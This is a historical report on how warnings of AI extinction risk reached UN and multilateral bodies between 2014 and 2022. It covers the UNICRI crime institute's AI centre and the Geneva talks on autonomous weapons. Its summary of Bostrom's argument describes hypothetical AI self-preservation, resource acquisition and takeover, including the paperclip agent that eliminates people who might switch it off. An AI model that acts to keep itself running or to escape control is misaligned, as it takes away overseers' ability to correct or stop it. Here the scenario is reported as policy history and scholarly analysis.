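# AI Catastrophic Risk on UN and Multilateral Agendas, 2014 to 2022

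## The risk claim in 2014 and how issues reach a UN agenda

Between 2014 and 2022, researchers told diplomats and international officials several times that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Governments wrote a great deal about AI in those years, at the United Nations and in other multilateral bodies (organisations through which many states act together), but almost none of the texts they agreed on included this claim. This section describes the claim as it stood in 2014 and how a warning becomes an international decision.

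### Existential risk

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. It means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second kind includes disasters that leave people alive. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a diplomacy report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, gives the example of survivors who can never rebuild society.

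Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that includes existential risk. It covers any risk of very great harm to much of the world's population, whether or not humanity could recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, put the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 1 to 5 per cent of everyone alive. That was a global catastrophe, but humanity recovered from it. In official documents, "catastrophic" may therefore refer to a pandemic rather than to extinction.

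Few people studied global catastrophic risk in 2014. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched a large catalogue of scholarly work and found about ten documents a year around 2010, compared with more than 150 in 2023. Most of the research came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace the field's beginnings to a group of transhumanists, who hoped technology would transform the human condition and feared that AI might ruin that future. One chapter criticizes the founding approach as elitist and calls for more democratic methods. The field's origins were unlikely to help it win support at the UN, where most delegations come from outside the two countries that produced most of the research.

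### The argument of *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in 2014, a year before its author, Bostrom, spoke in person at a UN briefing. "Superintelligence" means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the likely stage before it, means AI that can match people across the full range of those tasks. The book's argument has five steps.

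1. AI can probably reach the human level and go well past it. Software has advantages that brains lack, since engineers can copy it, edit it and give it more memory and processing power. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview, cited a survey of AI experts whose median answer was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by mid-century, and added that nobody knows.
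2. The last stretch could be fast. If one project pulls far enough ahead, its system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future alone. The academic John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) labels this the first mover thesis.
3. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, offers the example of an agent as clever as Einstein whose final goal is to count blades of grass.
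4. Very different final goals lead to the same sub-goals (the instrumental convergence thesis). Almost any agent does better at its task if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, gets smarter, improves its technology and acquires resources.
5. So the default outcome is catastrophe, unless the builders pick the final goal with great care. Bostrom's illustration is a superintelligent agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to eliminate people, who might switch it off, and a use for the atoms in their bodies.

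Step 2 is based on a simple equation. Bostrom sets the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equal to optimisation power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). While human engineers supply the effort, growth depends on how many of them there are. After some crossover point, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so effort rises with its intelligence. If *I* is intelligence, *R* is recalcitrance and *kI* is effort, growth is *kI*/*R*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows linearly. If *R* rises faster than that, growth slows down.

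The critics whom Brundage collects all dispute this step. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that exponentially growing complexity would block progress, meaning that *R* climbs steeply. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not super-intelligent. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world, because he saw intelligence as a name for many separate mental skills, with no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace looked for a strong link between spending on a technology and its later progress and found surprisingly little evidence of one.

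These are good objections to a sudden takeover by one machine. They weaken steps 3 and 4 less, since a system that arrives slowly can still have the wrong goal, though slowness would give people time to notice. Brundage concluded that the book hardly settles the question of speed, but that the possibility deserved serious research anyway. Opinion has since moved towards Bostrom's view, though it remains divided. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something equally bad.

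The book was also of limited use to diplomats, because it offered an alarming forecast and a research agenda for computer scientists but no obvious job for a foreign ministry. Brundage found little that anyone could act on in its closing chapters, which are about society as a whole. For instance, Bostrom proposes that superintelligence be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, but doesn't say how to get competing companies to sign up. In the interview, Bostrom called the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle", since there was no prospect of it happening.

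### Hawking's warnings

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking took a shorter version to a much larger public in an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking* (2014), which he signed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They expected weapons that choose their own targets in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term, and later a machine that could out-manipulate human leaders and develop weapons people could not understand. The article compared the world's preparations to answering a message from approaching aliens with a promise to leave the lights on. It argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone can control it.

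The four scientists mention the UN once, in the passage about weapons. When they discuss the long-term danger, they name four non-profit institutes and ask "all of us" to think about what to do.

Hawking went further in December. Asked about an upgrade to the system he used to communicate, he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). The next morning, New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, published *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014), which includes his reasoning that AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" while slow biological evolution holds humans back. These are steps 1 and 2 of Bostrom's argument. The quotation leaves out the steps about goals, which explain why a more intelligent machine would do any harm, and a sceptical official could fairly have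 asked for them.

### How the UN takes up an issue

The Global Priorities Project describes protection against existential risk as a global public good, which is a textbook reason to bring such a risk to an international body. A state that acts alone pays the whole cost of its protective work but gets only a small share of the benefit, so each state tends to do too little unless states act together.

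Member states make the decisions at the UN, and the secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, prepares meetings, writes papers and carries out those decisions. A staff member who is convinced of a danger may still have no authority to work on it, because an international body needs a mandate, a task that its member states formally give it.

The UN General Assembly can decide internal matters, but it can only recommend that governments change what they do. Its annual resolution on outer space does both. *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (2013) admits Belarus and Ghana to the space committee and notes that a legal subcommittee continued its work "as mandated by the General Assembly". It asks states to pay into a trust fund so that the Office for Outer Space Affairs, part of the secretariat, can give technical and legal advice. It also urges governments that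 have not joined the space treaties, which bind the states that join them, to consider doing so. Finally, it invites governments to follow a set of guidelines on space debris, which some already do voluntarily. These guidelines are soft law, meaning wording that states have accepted without taking on a legal duty, and so is most of what the General Assembly adopts.

The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote. Many UN bodies work this way, and some follow a strict consensus rule, under which a text passes only if no participating state objects. One firm refusal is enough to stop a sentence, so negotiators soon learn to drop the sentences that attract refusals. The Assembly can vote when states disagree, and at the same sitting it put other texts to recorded votes, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly, Taking Up Reports of Fourth Committee, Adopts New Resolution*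 (2013). Bodies bound by strict consensus do not have that option, so their most reluctant member limits how fast they can move.

A negotiated text records wording that states have agreed on, so it means something quite different from a report by experts or staff, even when both carry the UN emblem. For example, *Near-Earth Objects and Planetary Defence* (2018), a booklet on asteroids from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), has a foreword in which the office's director mentions having an asteroid as a namesake, a personal detail that a committee of governments would not have kept. Side events, which are talks or panels held beside official meetings, have the least formal weight and cannot decide anything. Experts like them because they are easy to get into, but delegates can attend and agree with everything said without committing their governments to anything.

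### A yardstick with four stages

These differences suggest a simple scale for how far an idea has progressed. The scale is this report's own, and no UN body uses it.

| Stage | What has happened | What governments have given |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | Someone has put the idea to delegates or officials in a briefing | Some attention |
| Written | Experts or staff have put it in a report | Nothing that binds them |
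| Agreed | States have accepted a negotiated text that contains it | Their word |
| Mandated | A body has the task of working on it, and money to do so | A standing commitment |

The scale measures how far a framing has advanced, meaning a description of a problem that decides which body handles it and which remedies seem relevant. AI can be at the top of the scale under one description while another has got no further than a lunchtime talk. The stages can also happen out of order, as states sometimes set up a body before they know what they want from it.

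### An example: asteroids

Near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets that pass close to Earth's orbit, took nineteen years to go through all four stages. UNOOSA organised a conference on them in New York in 1995, a year after a comet struck Jupiter. A larger UN space conference in 1999 recommended better coordination, and in 2001 the UN's space committee set up an Action Team of experts and space agency delegates to work on this.

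In 2008 an association of astronauts and cosmonauts sent the Action Team on Near-Earth Objects a report calling for a warning network and a group to plan missions that would push an asteroid off course (B612 Foundation, *Astronauts and cosmonauts call for global cooperation on asteroid threat*, 2013). People who knew what governments would accept then worked on the experts' proposal for four years. The team's *Near-Earth objects, 2012-2013* (2012) records the drafting session by session. During that time the University of Nebraska-Lincoln supplied a report on the legal questions, and experts held workshops on the warning network and on deflection missions, and a meeting on how to inform the public. The "mission planning and operations group" of the earlier drafts became a space mission planning *advisory* group, which leaves the decision to launch anything with governments.

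The last steps went quickly. A subcommittee endorsed the recommendations in February 2013, at a session in Vienna during which a 20-metre asteroid blew up over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The Action Team had finished the plan the previous December, so the explosion cannot have inspired it, though it may have helped win support. The full space committee endorsed the recommendations in June. In October the B612 Foundation, an American non-profit that works on asteroid detection, announced that the General Assembly had approved the measures. The approval apparently came from the Assembly's Fourth Committee, whose endorsement The Planetary Society's *One More U.N. Step Forward on NEOs* describes as a separate step. The Assembly itself welcomed the recommendations "with satisfaction" on 11 December 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network's steering committee first met on 13 and 14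 January 2014, and the planning group on 6 and 7 February, according to the Action Team on Near-Earth Objects (2014).

Governments had made it a condition that neither body cost the UN's regular budget anything. Space agencies funded them instead, so "mandated" is a slightly generous label. The arrangement still works. Kofler, in *Near Earth Asteroids*, describes how in January 2025 the network put the chance that a newly found asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 at 1.3 per cent. Because this was above the 1 per cent threshold for a warning, UNOOSA formally notified every member state for the first time. Within a month, further observations had all but ruled out an impact.

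Asteroids had advantages that AI lacked. Astronomers could count them, and by December 2012 had found 859 of an estimated 981 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. They could also show that prediction worked. In October 2008 they spotted a three-metre object some twenty hours before it reached the atmosphere, and forecast its arrival over northern Sudan to within two seconds. The American and European space agencies were already doing much of the work, so governments had only to agree to coordinate it. The Assembly's resolution refers to the "impact threat" and does not use the word "extinction", so a delegate could support it out of concern about smaller impacts, such as the one that broke windows in Chelyabinsk.

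### Five framings of AI

AI had at least five descriptions, whereas asteroids had one obvious description and one committee that matched it. In the extinction framing, AI is a technology that could escape human control and end or permanently disempower humanity. The weapons framing concerns machines that select and attack people without a human decision. In the crime and security framing, AI is a tool for criminals, terrorists and police. In the ethics and rights framing, it is a source of bias, opacity, surveillance and harm to human rights. In the development framing, it is a means to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and the main danger is unequal access.

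The UN system already had arms control forums, a crime research institute, an agency for science and culture, and development programmes. Each could take up one of the last four framings without a new mandate, but no UN body's existing mandate covered the extinction framing.

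## Expert briefings and the UNICRI centre, 2015 to 2019

The extinction framing reached UN headquarters through the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), a Turin-based body that researches crime and trains the officials who deal with it. On 7 October 2015, during the General Assembly's seventieth session, UNICRI and Georgia's diplomatic mission held a side event in New York on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended. The programme included a briefing on AI by Bostrom and Max Tegmark, one of the physicists who had signed Hawking's article the year before.

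### What the delegates heard

Tegmark (2015), in *AI safety at the United Nations*, wrote a week later that he and Bostrom had been invited to speak "about how to avoid AI risk". Tegmark begins speaking almost two hours into the UN's video, and Bostrom follows twenty minutes later.

The technology site Gizmodo published the fullest report, although it dated the meeting to 14 October, the date of Tegmark's note. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, gives 7 October. Gizmodo reported only the general points of Tegmark's talk, that AI could do society a great deal of good but could also get out of control quickly. Three months later, *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016) described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. Tegmark's talk to the delegates may have been similar.

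Bostrom told the meeting that the most critical difficulty with superintelligence is the control problem, meaning how to make sure that a system far cleverer than its makers still does what they want. He said that the solutions people quickly think of fail "on closer examination", and that engineers would need a working one before they built such a system. He also gave the delegates his definition of existential risk. "All the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category", he said, meaning that people cause them. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) also records this point. Humans had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, he said, but had no such record with the technologies of the coming century.

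He ended by asking for a research field devoted to the control problem, with top mathematicians and computer scientists in it, that would work closely with the people building AI. He also repeated his book's proposal that the technology serve all of humanity, and asked every long-range AI project to adopt it as a "common good principle".

Like the book, these requests gave foreign ministries little to do. The astronauts who wrote to the UN's asteroid team in 2008 had asked for two specific bodies that governments could set up. Bostrom might have asked for something similar, such as a standing panel of experts, but no report of the talk mentions it. He may have thought it was too early. On the forum LessWrong, where many readers already worried about AI, the thread *Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom speak about AI risk at UN* includes some amazement that "the global elite is taking it seriously"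 and a reminder that Bostrom had earlier doubted whether policy could help with AI yet, except perhaps through more funding.

### Why AI was on a CBRN programme

The organisers already had an audience for CBRN. UNICRI was helping to run an EU-funded network of CBRN centres in more than 50 countries. Georgia was the first country to adopt a national CBRN plan with UNICRI's support, and wanted to show other countries how it was done. Its ambassador also chaired the Group of Friends of CBRN Risk Mitigation and Security Governance, a group of UN members interested in the subject. The organisers could use these connections to introduce a new topic with little extra effort.

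UNICRI also gave the substantive reason that terrorists who had obtained CBRN material might use autonomous machines as "delivery mechanisms". This was a sensible worry in 2015. That April, a drone carrying radioactive material had landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office in Tokyo, and over the previous winter the French authorities had reported drones flying over nuclear sites at night.

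But the link applies to drones, not to superintelligence. A person uses a drone to do harm deliberately, whereas in Bostrom's argument the machine does harm that nobody wanted because its builders gave it the wrong goal. Police work and tighter controls on dangerous material help with the first danger but are almost irrelevant to the second, known as the control problem. UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, told the meeting that human progress had created opportunities with "an equal potential of being wisely or improperly exploited", and spoke of a duty to prevent deliberate misuse, which covers criminal uses of AI but not unintended harm.

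UNICRI's published account of the meeting left out superintelligence and the names of both speakers. Delegates had heard AI described as an extinction risk, but the account included only the part about terrorists.

### Briefings, courses and a "risk-benefit duality"

UNICRI's AI programme began before Bostrom spoke, though UNICRI has given different launch dates for it. One UNICRI page gives 2015, and another, *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, gives early 2015. UNICRI's press release on the centre in The Hague (UNICRI, 2017) gives 2014, as does a summary of the release by IISD (2017), a news service on sustainable development. The programme's manager, Irakli Beridze, also gave 2014 in an article for a diplomats' magazine (Beridze, *UNICRI Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*). In October 2015 UNICRI was already describing the programme as one on the "security implications"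 of AI and robotics.

The next briefing was for delegates to the yearly conference on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in The Hague on 30 November 2015. UNICRI ran it with the convention's own organisation, the OPCW, and a local security-sector association. The programme in Hague Security Delta's *Conference of States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) includes a live display of a remotely piloted aircraft. UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) reports that the OPCW's deputy head, Hamid Ali Rao, thought such aircraft could help detect chemicals where inspectors could not safely go, and that experts warned that criminals and terrorists could exploit them. The passage ends with the claim that progress towards AGI or superintelligence "may even pose societal risks of an existential nature", without naming a speaker or explaining how the harm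 would come about. This is about as far as UNICRI's writing went in presenting AI as an extinction risk.

In March 2016 UNICRI and the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch foreign policy institute, taught a two-day course for journalists and officials from nearly 30 countries to encourage more reliable reporting. According to UNICRI's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one of the teachers, the robotics editor Hallie Siegel, complained that the popular imagination "tends to conjure Terminator-style robots taking over the world". Niel Bowerman, a speaker from Oxford, was also on the programme. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, gave the closing message. He wanted balanced regulation that placed responsibility on "the humans behind the robots".

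Smith announced a permanent centre on 29 September 2016, during the next General Assembly session. She said its aim was to "enhance understanding of the risk-benefit duality of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics", so that officials could start discussing the risks and possible solutions "in an appropriate and balanced manner". UNICRI used the phrase "risk-benefit duality" for years afterwards, probably because it was acceptable both to countries that hoped to sell AI and to countries that feared it. But the phrase is too broad to be of much use, since it covers both junk email and human extinction and does not help officials decide which deserves more attention.

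Two months later Beridze briefed the chemical weapons conference again. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016), the slides for the briefing, started with military drones and went on to four examples of AI serving the Sustainable Development Goals, such as predicting disease outbreaks. Slides on robot inspectors and the drone incidents in Tokyo and France followed. Next came a slide with only a title, "An Existential Risk?", and then one on international law. Existential risk took up one slide of about thirty, though Beridze may have spoken about it at length.

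According to the same presentation, UNICRI discussed "emerging technologies" with the academics Tegmark and Bostrom at the 2015 General Assembly, and its guest at another CBRN side event in October 2016, this one about terrorism, was Landon Downs of 1QBit, a quantum computing company.

In February 2017, UNICRI held a workshop for journalists and security professionals at Cambridge. The speakers still included the Future of Humanity Institute, represented by Kyle Scott, along with Stephen Cave of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. UNICRI's *Understanding the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2017) quotes Sharkey but neither Scott nor Cave. Sharkey told the journalists that "AI development is not posing any threat" and that the threat lay in how humans apply it. He also asked them to leave "terminators" out of their reporting. Bostrom's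 argument directly contradicts Sharkey's claim about AI development, but UNICRI did not record anyone at the workshop pointing this out.

### The centre opens and the press reports a warning

Smith and the Dutch ambassador Johan van der Werff signed the agreement for the centre on 7 September 2017. In its announcement, UNICRI first listed benefits in areas from health and education to crime prevention and justice, then warned that progress "will not be costless" if societies are unprepared. The centre was to follow developments, build a network of experts and contribute to policy.

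Newspaper coverage was more dramatic, beginning with an interview Beridze gave to the Dutch daily De Telegraaf. Dutch News' *UN to set up AI and robot monitoring station in The Hague* (2017) summarised the interview in English, reporting that the biggest threat was the speed of change, which could "make for instability if society does not adapt quickly enough". The new office would look at issues ranging from mass unemployment to criminals' use of AI and would have two or three staff.

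The Guardian reported this, and other outlets repeated the Guardian's report. Their headlines dropped the "if". International Business Times' *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute* called it a "scary-as-hell warning", and Futurism's *UN* added killer robots that might direct themselves and quotations from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Further down, both outlets printed Beridze's sentence with its condition intact. They also printed his next remark, which hardly fits the headlines. He said the centre did not want to argue for "a ban or a brake on technologies". He wanted concrete projects for the Sustainable Development Goals and promised that the centre would not be "a talking club".

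Beridze had been talking about people losing their jobs faster than societies could cope. In its early description of the centre, UNICRI linked job losses to crime, arguing that automation would put people out of work and so lead to unmanaged migration and higher crime rates, with developing countries suffering most. Whether or not this forecast is right, it allowed UNICRI to treat unemployment as a crime problem, which is much harder to do with human extinction.

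A small office had described a transition problem, but the headlines made it sound as if a UN body had warned that AI endangered the world. Tech Wire Asia's *Capturing the UN's thoughts on the future of AI and robotics* reports a later interview, given before an INTERPOL event in Singapore, in which Beridze was calmer still. He did not expect automation to leave humans "out of the equation", although he admitted that workers who lost their jobs did not yet have a safety net. His main worry was cyberattacks run by AI, because an AI attacker adapts quickly and does not need to sleep or eat.

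### Police work

By then the centre's main partner was INTERPOL, the international police organisation. In July 2018, in Singapore, the two held what they described as the first global meeting on AI and law enforcement. The 47 participants included 25 from police and other law enforcement agencies in 13 countries, 14 from industry and five academics. Agencies brought posters of their own projects and sorted them by stage of development. The only two projects approved for use were a program that spots legally privileged documents and a system that predicts where and when crimes will happen. The prototypes included patrol robots and tools for forecasting political protests.

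UNICRI and INTERPOL's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019), the report on the meeting, shows most clearly how the extinction framing receded. AGI and superintelligence have short entries in the glossary. In the main text, human-level intelligence is "still a distant notion" and systems at or beyond that level "may one day be a reality", but the concern for police for now is narrow AI, which does specific tasks. This was a fair description of police priorities and a reasonable view of the technology in 2018, when far fewer people expected rapid progress.

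The crime framing did not clearly have better evidence behind it than the concern about extinction. UNICRI and INTERPOL took their list of dangers from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018), which covers digital attacks such as automated phishing, political attacks such as faked video, and physical attacks such as armed drones that recognise faces. When the two organisations looked for real cases, they found a few drone incidents and admitted to a "lack of empirical evidence" that criminals were using the technology in any serious way. They recommended preparing anyway, because AI was getting cheaper and easier to use. This reasoning was good, and events have borne it out. People worried about extinction argue the same way, but nobody at UNICRI seems to have concluded that the longer-term danger deserved the same treatment.

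The UNICRI and INTERPOL report draws on Future of Humanity Institute work in its discussion of what will become of policing as a profession. It cites *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, for the forecast that machines would take about 120 years to automate all labour. It omits the survey's question about how likely human-level AI was to have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, to which the median answer was 5 per cent.

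The centre presented the report at UN headquarters on 2 April 2019, at an event titled *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics - Reshaping the Future of Crime, Terrorism and Security*. Georgia again co-hosted, with INTERPOL, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The audience of 150 was about the size of Bostrom's, but the speakers listed in UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019) came from organisations such as the New York Police Department, NATO's communications agency, Google and PredPol, a company that sells crime prediction software. They discussed human rights, transparency and the misuse of AI by criminals.

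Ambassadors and officials attended the centre's formal launch at the Peace Palace in The Hague on 10 July 2019, nearly two years after the agreement. UNICRI (2019) described the centre's purpose as understanding AI "from the perspective of crime, justice and security", and its final aim as a future free of violence and crime. The centre's work over the next three years kept to that purpose. It published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on criminals, with Europol and the security company Trend Micro, and *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021) with the UN's counter-terrorism centre. It also began a set of practical guides for police forces that use AI, working with INTERPOL and funded by the EU, which GFCE's *The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI)* lists among the centre's projects.

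### Funders, the crime mandate and two explanations

UNICRI's acting director reminded governments in 2025 that the institute was an "exclusively voluntary funded entity", and traced its mandate to a 1965 resolution on crime prevention and criminal justice (UNICRI's *Briefing by the Acting Director* (2025)). For 2017, the year the centre opened, UNICRI lists its main donors as the European Union and its Commission, six governments including those of Italy, the Netherlands and the United States, and unnamed companies, foundations and international organisations.

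The centre's supporters were the Dutch foreign ministry, the city of The Hague and 1QBit, the company whose representative had spoken in 2016. The crime framing served the interests of all three. The Hague promotes itself as a city of peace and justice, and its deputy mayor said at the launch that she hoped more UN-related organisations would come. The EU already paid for UNICRI's CBRN network and could pay for police guides on the same terms. A project on the control problem would have needed a different kind of donor, one willing to fund mathematics at a crime institute, and such a donor would more likely have chosen a university.

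UNICRI's mandate constrained its AI centre less than its funding did. The mandate includes "emerging security threats", and a determined director could have studied extinction risk from superintelligence under that heading without asking permission. Governments were not supervising the institute closely either. UNICRI notes that in 2023 the UN's Economic and Social Council passed its first resolution on the institute's work as a whole since 1968. But each year the centre had to produce something that ministries and police forces would fund again, which favoured training courses because they are easy to count.

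UNICRI never gave the extinction framing a project, a budget or a page of its own, so it can hardly be said to have adopted the idea and then dropped it. The framing appeared in the 2015 briefing, in one sentence from The Hague that November and on a slide a year later, but by 2019 it appeared only in the glossary. A less charitable explanation is that Bostrom and Tegmark were at the briefing to draw a crowd, which would fit with Beridze putting both names on a slide about the programme's achievements. In a 2018 interview published by Global Initiative, which works on organised crime, he described the General Assembly events of 2015 and 2016 as raising "a general awareness" and said that the focus since 2017 had been criminal justice, crime prevention and security.

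The crowd-drawing explanation does not fit the rest of the record well, though. UNICRI left the famous names out of its report of the meeting, which an institute that wanted to trade on them would hardly have done. It also mentioned existential risk to chemical weapons delegates, who were in The Hague anyway, and kept inviting people from Oxford, though it needed to do neither to draw a crowd. The Future of Humanity Institute attended the Singapore police meeting in 2018. Beridze also told his interviewer that the UN should identify risks "whether minimal or substantial in nature", which does not rule out catastrophic ones.

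The extinction framing probably disappeared from UNICRI's work without anyone rejecting it. The staff were curious about AI in general and began by collecting whatever experts said about it, including the most alarming claims. When the programme became a centre with an office and sponsors, they kept what matched their job. The extinction framing was lost because no member of staff was responsible for it and the experts who had raised it had not asked UNICRI to do anything in particular. Internal UNICRI papers could still prove this explanation wrong, for instance by showing that a donor objected, but none are public.

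### The centre in 2026

The centre is still in The Hague, and Beridze still runs it. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) lists priorities that include criminal and terrorist use of AI, deepfakes, rules for facial recognition, and software that helps investigators find child sexual abuse material. The list does not include AGI or superintelligence. The centre also studies AI in courts and prisons.

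## The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons

While UNICRI's AI programme was turning towards police work, diplomats in Geneva were discussing AI as a weapon, on specific instructions from governments. Their subject was lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The best-known precedent is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them.

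The Geneva talks were the obvious forum for anyone who wanted governments to worry about AI, because they were the only place at the UN where states met year after year to discuss machines killing people.

### From a human rights report to a yearly meeting

Lethal autonomous weapons came to the UN as a human rights question. In an April 2013 report, Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and the Human Rights Council's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, an independent expert role, asked states to pause before anyone built "lethal autonomous robotics" and to declare national moratoria in the meantime. Heyns argued that before a weapon exists, people know too little about its risks to write good rules, and once it exists, the people with a stake in it resist them. Governments said they had no plans to use such robots in war, but Heyns noted that armies had also used aeroplanes and drones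 only for surveillance at first.

Heyns also argued that a country that risks no soldiers may go to war more readily, and that other states and armed groups would acquire the same systems. He warned that when a robot kills unlawfully, the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander can each blame someone else, so perhaps nobody would be held responsible. He added that even a robot that followed the laws of war perfectly perhaps should not decide who dies, because machines "lack morality and mortality". Heyns acknowledged that robots don't take revenge or rape, and that a robot can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, which a frightened soldier may not manage.

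Heyns said little about the kind of AI that worried Bostrom. He wrote that "strong artificial intelligence", meaning machines with minds like ours, was "not currently in the picture", and in a footnote he extended the remark to the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence could grow beyond human understanding. More importantly, he assumed that people would stay in a "wider loop", where they set the robots' ultimate goals, switch them on and, if necessary, switch them off. A year later, Bostrom's book disputed both parts of that assumption, the control over goals and the ability to switch the machines off. Heyns was right about the robots of 2013, but the Geneva talks inherited his assumption, and nobody there had the job of re-examining it.

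The Human Rights Council discussed the report on 30 May 2013. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons, counted twenty-four states in the debate in its summary, *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban like the one on blinding lasers. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium, and only the United Kingdom rejected one. Brazil and France suggested moving the subject to the CCW.

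The move changed the scope of the debate. Human rights law protects life in peacetime as well as in war and applies to police as well as soldiers, whereas the CCW deals with the laws of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL). The Human Rights Council can also settle disagreements by vote, while the CCW decides strictly by consensus.

Campaigners still pushed for the move to the CCW. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in London in April 2013, wanted a treaty, which the CCW's parties could negotiate. According to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, groups took up Heyns's call and pressed the parties to hold an expert meeting. The parties agreed that November.

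Three informal meetings followed, in the spring of 2014, 2015 and 2016. Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 87 states at the first, 90 at the second and 94 at the third, an unusually high turnout for informal meetings of experts. The meetings had no power to make decisions. Under the 2015 mandate, reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair reported "under his or her own responsibility", so the report did not commit any government. The 2016 mandate, also on UNODA's site, allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus. That December, the fifth of the treaty's five-yearly review conferences set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

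The group's name is slightly misleading, since its members are government delegations and any party to the treaty can take part. It first met in November 2017 under an Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, after the UN cancelled a session planned for August because a few states had not paid their dues. The weapons framing had now reached the "mandated" stage of the four-stage scale, although governments had not yet agreed on any statement about LAWS.

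### What the researchers told the diplomats

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the four scientists who signed Hawking's 2014 article, spoke on the first day of the April 2015 meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* shows that UNICRI also spoke that week. The New Atlantis (2015) published an account of Russell's talk by a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons.

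Russell told the delegates that computers already recognised faces and a thousand kinds of object as well as people do, and flew aircraft better. He regretted that the Terminator had become the symbol of autonomous weapons, because a metal humanoid would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon build. He saw small flying drones as the real prospect. They cannot carry much, so they would aim at vulnerable places such as the eyes, although a gram of shaped explosive would go through a skull. He said such weapons would be limited by physics rather than by AI.

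He then complained that the diplomats were asking only whether the next generation of weapons would be acceptable. He said they should ask where the arms race would end and whether humanity wanted that outcome. He also asked whether, "given long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence", it was sensible to begin by arming it.

That question brought the extinction framing into the weapons talks. According to the same account, China's statement also took up the theme, calling autonomous weapons a threat to humanity and noting Russell and Hawking's warnings about out-of-control "superintelligent" AI. China, a permanent member of the Security Council, thus apparently raised superintelligence in a UN meeting six months before Bostrom briefed delegates in New York. The evidence is thin because the writer missed most of the opening statements and China had not yet put its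 text online. If the account is right, the usual story that scientists raise the idea and diplomats ignore it is too simple.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark helped to found, published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers, which Hawking and Elon Musk also signed. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They argued that if one major power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race was practically inevitable, and that the weapons would spread further than nuclear ones because they need no rare materials. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", available to terrorists, dictators and warlords seeking to carry out ethnic cleansing. The signatories also feared a public backlash against their own field. The letter did not mention machines escaping human control, although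 several of the most prominent signatories had often discussed that risk elsewhere.

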